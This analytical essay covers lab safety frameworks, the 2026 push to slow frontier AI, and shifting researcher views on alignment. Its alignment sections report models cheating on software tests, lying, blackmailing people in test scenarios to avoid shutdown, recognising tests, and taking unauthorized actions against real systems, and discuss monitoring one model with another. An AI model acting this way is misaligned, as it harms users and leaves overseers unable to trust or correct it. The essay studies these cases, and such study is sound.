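The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strict protections and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3, it starts from weaker protections and strengthens them only on good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack such evidence, so the weaker protections will often stay in place.

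Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks pausing is right. Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026, when it held back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The first big threshold

The new policy soon faced a test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research tools help to double the rate of progress. Doubling the rate has a precise meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would bring a gain of

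$$9 \times 9 = 81 \text{ times.}$$

Version 3.4 narrowed this definition. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. If progress without AI would have slowed to 3x a year and AI tools brought it back up to 9x, AI would have doubled the rate, since 9x is two successive gains of 3x. The threshold still would not be met, because progress had already reached 9x a year without AI. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that.

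In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which thought the company might already have crossed the threshold, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

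On 10 November, in an amendment to the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold, but it was uncertain.

Under the old policy, a declaration like this could have required Anthropic to pause or slow down sharply. Version 3.0's threshold matched Anthropic's earlier definition of its highest level of research automation. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that people generally understood the old rules to require protection against state-backed thieves at that level. He saw no plausible way to provide it within about two years unless Anthropic paused or slowed down nearly as much. Because the old rules depended on what a model could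 do and not on forecasts, they might not have applied yet in November, but they would have been close to applying.

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. It also has to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. None of these measures requires it to slow down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the jailbreak goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but it had been only moderately confident of reaching it, so the goal wasn't trivial.

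### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a trial version. It rated models from low to critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and would continue developing one only if its risk was high or lower. These limits applied regardless of what other companies did.

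The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said other policies would cover it. Adler, the safety researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, pointed out that it had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among the changes. But OpenAI also began to study whether models hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, both of which are directly relevant to alignment.

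OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability unprotected. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for each capability and a first approach to models that might deceive their developers. It also presented its protections as recommendations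 for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took the same position a year later. DeepMind's September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded the guidance on models that might resist human control.

| Lab and date | How protections depend on rivals |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Looser only in an extreme emergency |
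| Anthropic, October 2024 | May be lower if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Strictest only with a clear lead or if all close rivals are careful |

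All three labs adopted broad competitor clauses between October 2024 and April 2025, less than a year after signing the Seoul commitments of May 2024. In those commitments, they had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set, with no exception for careless rivals.

Competitor clauses are not necessarily bad for safety. Conditional restraint can work if firms can see what their rivals are doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's clause comes closest to meeting that condition because releases are public. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was about to reach a threshold, which would have been much harder for outsiders to check.

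### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, defended the rewrite at length on LessWrong. He wrote that the policies he had helped METR design were meant to push companies to build protections in time, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a core aim, and said that none of the actual aims depended on unbreakable promises.

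He pointed out that METR's original description had included an escape clause. METR feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that companies let themselves continue in that case. But a company using the clause was supposed to tell its staff, board and the government that its work was no longer safe, and to be accountable for the decision to continue. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

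His strongest argument was that the old rules rewarded bad risk assessment. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, everyone there has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic's trouble with Opus 4.6 fits this argument, since the company was relying on subjective judgements to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. So does its decision in November to declare a higher threshold met on the basis of forecasts, which it would hardly have done if it had faced a shutdown. But investors can sue over misleading listing documents, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank.

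Karnofsky also credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, which he believed would not have happened without something very like the RSP. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because of pressure from the policy. Many departments then had to cooperate to install the classifiers, keep their running costs low, deal with wrongly blocked customers and decide who should get an exemption. He wasn't certain this was the best use of so much effort. But the case suggests that a written target can get a large company to do safety work it would otherwise neglect, provided the target is achievable.

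Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. They said this when he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and told him the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He said nobody had told him that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose own statements he found reasonable and consistent.

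Evan Hubinger, one of the policy's early defenders at Anthropic, answered that the old text had stated clearly when the company would pause, even though Anthropic had since changed it. But Habryka thought that if the leadership could rewrite the policy whenever it disagreed with the result, a pause really depended on whether the leadership wanted one. The current procedure gives his objection some force. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the new version can take effect the day it is published.

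Other critics said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky said this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Some commenters said they had expected the change. One complained that almost nobody had mentioned how much money Karnofsky's household and Amodei stood to make when Anthropic went public.

Anthropic never used the escape clause, so the clause doesn't settle the argument in its favour. In version 3 the company says that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". Because it removed the promise in advance, it never had to make the announcement METR had wanted, that it was going ahead unsafely. Karnofsky considered keeping the old rules until that situation arose, but decided against it mainly because they were already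 distorting Anthropic's risk assessments and safety planning.

The critics have the better case about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Karnofsky himself wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

They view the rewrite as a whole more favourably. They disliked it at first, mostly because it dropped the promise to pause, but warmed to it after studying the risk reports and the roadmap. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the company kept the promise and then relied on the escape clause, it would be tempted to argue that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. OpenAI faces the same temptation,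 because its clause requires it to find that any relaxation adds no meaningful risk.

But Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that it wasn't pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied it should. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

### Pressure from rivals, and lessons learned

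Even without competitors, Anthropic would probably have given up the fixed safety margins and the tests chosen in advance, because the science behind them was poor. It would also have learned that thresholds are blurry, and that a roadmap with achievable goals gets more done than a standard nobody knows how to meet. The risk reports also grew out of experience, since Anthropic found weaknesses in its protections by writing its 2025 report on safeguards.

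Anthropic itself gives competition as its reason for dropping the promise to pause, the most important of these changes. A company without rivals would have had much less reason to drop the promise. Waiting would have cost it revenue, but no careless developer could have overtaken it. The clauses at OpenAI and DeepMind also refer explicitly to other developers.

Other changes are harder to classify. Even a company with no rivals might have narrowed its security standard or removed a threshold it was about to reach, because these rules were expensive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, listed the loss of the promise among nine criticisms of Anthropic. Calvin also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker framework to satisfy the new state and European laws, with no binding rules on its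 internal use of models. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, so some of the weakening may be a side effect of regulation.

Karnofsky put more of the blame on governments. He wrote that political will to slow AI down for safety had fallen well short of his hopes, though he had known this for some time before the rewrite. He thought that regulators were far more willing to require what companies already did than to require anything new, and that no law had come close to requiring a pause. A commenter objected that the European code of practice lets companies proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. That is a real condition, but the company judges the risks itself, using methods from its own framework.

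The difficulty of making very powerful systems safe also contributed to the change. Karnofsky was not confident that even an all-out effort would succeed in time, so a promise to wait until the systems were safe might have meant waiting for years.

Karnofsky, who had helped design these policies, also wrote in 2026 that he didn't believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of one. Critics of the labs had argued the same in 2023, when supporters of the RSP were presenting it as a more practical alternative to an immediate pause. Karnofsky thought it was better for regulators to know this.

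## Developers ask for a slower pace in 2026

The labs soon supported Karnofsky's view that no leading lab would slow down much by itself. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. One person quoted in Scientific American doubted that even the American labs would manage it, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". By September Musk and the heads of the other leading labs had all said they favoured going slower.

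### The open letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It later had 1,386.

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. The signatories didn't say what the tools would be, but a lab that agreed to slow down would at least need a way to check that its rivals were doing the same.

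Their reasoning resembled the race models. The labs believe they may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. Society may then want to buy time, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This situation matches the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where no firm gains by slowing down alone.

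Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind. Sutskever and Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, signed as employees of two competing labs. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. This matters because a lab has little reason to suggest slowing down if it thinks no other lab is willing to.

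OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, though it expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

### Amodei's two essays

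On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, much as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first.

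Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei, while Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make some of this compulsory. Labs would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training, its use inside the lab or its release.

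Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He sees danger in a model building its successor, which builds another, without people understanding the process, but he does not object to a model writing code for filtering data. Under his rule, a lab with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could make the wait much longer.

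He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Altman and his OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that even if labs aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

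OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Labs would not train models with scores below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought this would help, but less than other limits, because developers could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledged that it misses improvements made later in training.

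### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic took three steps without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.

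Anthropic had already suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the new training delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, and that no incident had prompted this one, according to Amodei.

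Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, which the new model will benefit from when training starts in January.

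A rough calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose that having the next model would make research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late then costs

$$42 \times 0.06 \approx 2.5 \text{ days of progress.}$$

The 6% is invented, and the project's forecasting model is much more elaborate. Lifland also thinks that model slightly underestimates the delay.

Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model, so their effects add up. Lifland's estimates in the table assume that labs keep to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

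| Milestone | Postponed by a 14-day wait | Postponed by a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

Even the 60-day wait would therefore gain about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped for a year or two. The gain is small because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the same project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts fully automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, so a few weeks would not change much.

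These figures measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model better aligned and harder to steal, the delay may reduce risk by more than 2 to 3 days suggests. If research loses only a few days, Anthropic also gives up less of its technical lead than "six weeks" implies, although it will probably wait longer for revenue from the new model.

### Why the labs are asking

The simplest explanation is that lab leaders sincerely think racing has become too dangerous. VandeHei and Allen concluded that AI companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he and Altman didn't blame competition alone. The misbehaviour that alarmed Amodei came from OpenAI's models, and Altman and Brockman's warning would apply even to a lab with no rivals.

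David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would favour the companies asking for them. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. He had told the labs in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, and he preferred product liability to government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

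Sacks has a point about cost if the testing rules cover small models, but it is much weaker against the waiting period, which applies to labs using frontier models to build stronger ones. A company seeking protection would also be unlikely to make some of Amodei's other requests. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and he wants most state laws to be allowed to go further than federal law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

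Still, Anthropic could profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. He published the second less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A rule that slows everyone equally helps the leader stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. This doesn't show that he is insincere, because in the race models firms want a common limit out of self-interest, and the limit makes everyone else safer too.

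The warnings had achieved little as lobbying by December. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Other critics thought the labs were doing far less than their own warnings called for. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. After learning of the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland was more welcoming and saw some value in practising a waiting period, but wanted labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international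 slowdown.

### Whether pessimists should change their minds

People who thought lab leaders didn't take the danger seriously have good reason to reconsider. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together only if they think the danger is large enough and can see what their rivals are doing. The leading labs now seem much closer to meeting the first condition but not the second, which is why the letter's signatories asked for tools that would make rivals' work easier to see.

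People who expected the labs to see the danger and race anyway have less reason to change their minds. Anthropic's delays are a small exception to that prediction, and they went beyond what its safety framework has required since the company dropped its promise to pause in February. But Anthropic still won't stop alone, and in Gan's model one lab slowing down achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Given this evidence, the hypothetical researcher who considers three levels of developer care could justifiably move some probability from "careless" to "rushed", but not much to "careful".

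Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to settle the question if the company lets them examine its training plans and publish what they find.

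The labs will face harder choices in January. Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment meet the higher standard it set, when another postponement would shrink its lead further. A new Congress will also take office, and the labs will have to say which binding rules they support.

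## Whether pessimism about the technical problem fell

Between 2023 and 2026, several prominent researchers became more hopeful about alignment, mostly for AI about as capable as human researchers. They still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, and some of their colleagues became no more hopeful. The main surveys of the field used different questions and different respondents, so they can't show how common each view became.

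### Researchers who became more hopeful

In early 2025, Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that the problem of misalignment in AI able to replace AGI researchers had looked "really hard" to him five years earlier. He now thought that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with most of it, but he had become drastically more pessimistic about how many of them companies would take.

His technical pessimism began to fall before 2023. By that year he had already lowered his estimate of the danger a long way, to a 10–20% chance of takeover if labs built transformative AI within ten years and followed the safety plan he then favoured. He was also becoming more hopeful that labs would be much more careful than his plan assumed, though he later lost that hope.

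Leike described becoming more worried about alignment, then less, in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), which he wrote after moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. In early 2025, labs were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting good results. Researchers had long feared that this kind of training would teach models to pursue their own goals and deceive people along the way. Among the first heavily trained models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he later said had not aged well.

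Leike became more hopeful mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI system tries to make the model under test misbehave in a given scenario and another judges the result. In one scenario, for example, the model is about to be shut down and can prevent it only by harming people. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

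Simple remedies had worked surprisingly well. After Anthropic added some training examples and exercises aimed at harmful behaviour by AI agents, such as the blackmail, the measured rate of such behaviour fell to roughly zero and stayed there.

The scores could have risen because the models had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked into this and found training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice it was being tested. After Anthropic removed the data, the model noticed less often and also behaved better. Leike concluded that test recognition affected the scores, but only a little compared with the real progress. He didn't claim to know whether the same was true of other companies' models.

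Leike wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment, but he had been fairly optimistic all along. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". By May 2024 he had lost confidence in OpenAI and left. His case is good evidence that someone can come to distrust a lab without first becoming more pessimistic or more optimistic about the science.

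Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also thinks a takeover has become less likely. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he imagines that AGI's arrival has gone very badly and asks what might have caused this. He considers misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. But his best guess is what he calls a "hot mess", in which many problems combine, with no single cause. He compares it with the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

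In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in an attack. The US government panics and keeps new models from the public, so that only the labs and the security services have them. China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Racing and bad government decisions cause much of the harm in this story, but careless labs are not the main cause.

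Barak doesn't rule out a takeover through a series of models in which each helps to build and align the next. But he thinks the evidence of the last few years has made it less likely, because today's models show what he calls "bounded misalignment". When a model fails to do what a user wants, its behaviour is still related to the task. It may follow the letter of an instruction and ignore the intention, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. It usually doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He points out that models can already carry out long plans, and that one refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning whose summary filled 125 pages.

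If Barak is right, developers can use one model to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire, even if the monitor is the more capable model. He accepts that stronger models may scheme secretly and that testing for this will get harder.

He also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI does more of the work of improving AI, because staying the same would require an unlikely balance. He thinks developers can make it shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries. This view is optimistic about the science, but it makes the outcome depend on whether labs do that work.

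### Researchers who stayed worried

In late 2025, about two months before Leike's essay, Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. Like Leike, he considered most current models "pretty well aligned". He even thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human. He thanked Leike and Shlegeris, among others, for comments and discussion, so they presumably disagreed despite knowing one another's arguments.

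They may not disagree very much. Leike also calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem, and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be more like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He is optimistic because he plans to avoid facing that problem directly. He wants to build a model as good at alignment research as his own team, and one the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. People could still check this model's work, and the model would then help align its successors.

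Hubinger was no more optimistic in September 2026, when he responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known writer, also remained deeply pessimistic, and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025.

Greenblatt gave estimates in 2025 and 2026 for broadly the same circumstances, which are a better test of whether pessimism fell than a general statement of optimism. His estimate of the risk under Plan A rose, though perhaps only because he was assuming less perfect cooperation the second time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) also quotes him calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

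| Researcher | Earlier view | Later view | Technical pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | A really hard problem (about 2020) | About 40 measures would deal with most of it (early 2025) | Fell |
| Leike | Fairly optimistic (2023), then nervous (early 2025) | More optimistic than ever (January 2026) | Rose, then fell |
| Barak | No dated estimate | Takeover less likely than before (July 2026) | Fell |
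| Hubinger | Hard and unsolved (late 2025) | No plan for superintelligence (September 2026) | Held steady |
| Greenblatt | 7% risk with strong cooperation (October 2025) | About 19% (July 2026) | Unclear |

The people in the table are too few and too unusual to represent the field. Barak and Leike work at labs, where they can see evidence that outsiders can't but also have a stake in the labs' success. But Hubinger also works at a lab, Anthropic, so a lab job doesn't by itself make people optimistic. His two statements are less than a year apart and don't show how worried he was in 2023.

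The first two readings of the shift, that technical pessimism fell and that it held steady, can both be right if they refer to different systems. Shlegeris and Leike became more hopeful about AI that could do the work of human researchers, while Hubinger and Leike still regarded the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved. A survey question about "alignment" that doesn't specify how capable the AI is would mix opinions about these two kinds of system.

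Leike expects the first kind of AI to help align the second. But he warns that once AI does most of the research, it may improve so quickly that people have little time left to solve this harder problem. How much time they have depends partly on whether the labs slow down, so even a researcher who shares his optimism has reason to worry about racing.

### Evidence from 2026

Both sides found support in the year's results. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite unlike facing the temptation oneself. This is encouraging because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

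When the researchers in the same experiments trained models directly on cases that resembled the test, the models did better on the test but not on separate audits. A lab that relied on the test alone would have wrongly thought it had fixed the problem.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was gloomier, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed only that good generalisation is possible. But it weakens the assumption that a model which behaves well in audits will behave well elsewhere.

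The hacking incidents gave a practical example, because Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the severe misalignment it later found in Claude Mythos 5. In his January essay, Leike had relied mainly on such checks, so readers who became more hopeful had good reason to lose some of that hope by the autumn.

The incidents fit Barak's account better. The models that broke into real systems were recklessly pursuing the tasks their developers had given them, and nobody has reported that they had a secret goal of their own. Barak calls this kind of misalignment bounded, and the incidents also support his warning that it can be extremely harmful when models do high-stakes work.

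Researchers dispute whether this evidence applies to superintelligence. Pessimists can argue that today's models reveal little about the hard parts of the problem, which begin when people can no longer check an AI's work. One reply is that older arguments for doom led people to expect an intelligent machine to be a ruthless optimiser, but language models turned out to behave more like people. That failed prediction should make anyone less confident in the arguments behind it, though it doesn't show what more training with rewards will do.

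A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* raised a different objection to Leike's plan to hand over alignment research. Human scientists working in separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, so science tends to correct itself. If copies of one model did most of the research, they might all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice it. People couldn't solve this by checking only the difficult judgements, because every part of research involves judgement, including choosing which results to plot and how to write the code.

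Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting findings many times. That would catch random errors, but copies of a model would repeat any error caused by a blind spot they share. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and wasn't sure why. He thinks researchers can work around this difficulty by making more kinds of alignment work measurable, and by letting models try many ideas and keeping the good ones.

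### What the surveys show

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, conducted in 2023 and early 2024, give some idea of where opinion started. When interviewees were asked how safety researchers might prevent a catastrophe, technical solutions were among the most common answers, along with a culture of safety in AI research and sensible regulation. This suggests that the people who proposed technical solutions had not given up on alignment. Asked about the field's mistakes, some interviewees mentioned its support for the leading AGI companies, which they thought had encouraged racing.

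The interviewer pointed readers to a larger survey for firmer numbers, published in 2021, in which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers about the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Asking the same people those questions again would be one of the better ways to find out whether the field's fears had moved from technology to institutions.

The next survey, in 2024, was broader but asked different questions. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, whom it recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. About two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

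This is evidence of widespread technical pessimism in 2024, but not of extreme pessimism. Someone can think research is behind schedule without thinking the problem is nearly impossible. Whether research is behind schedule also depends on how soon AGI will arrive, and therefore on how fast the labs develop it.

Respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve alignment, the approach Leike's optimism depends on. If a similar group had come to favour that approach by 2026, it would suggest that more researchers shared his reasons for hope.

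A repeat of the survey could still mislead, because the field was growing so fast. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers who responded had been involved for two years or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those people all put the risk at 50% and the newcomers all put it at 20%. The average before the newcomers arrived would have been 50%, and the average afterwards would be

$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 32\%.$$

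Pessimism about the technical problem would have fallen by more than a third across the field without anyone changing their mind. Researchers would need to survey the same people over time to tell this apart from a real change of view.

Researchers sometimes misjudge what their colleagues think. AE Studio also asked people to predict how others in the field would answer. They judged the popularity of research directions well, but wrongly expected most of their colleagues to think AGI would arrive within five years. They also wrongly expected others to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible. A researcher who reports that "everyone" has become more optimistic, or more worried about the labs, could be just as wrong.

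### A snapshot of 272 experts

The largest recent survey compares technical and institutional risks directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and may revise their own.

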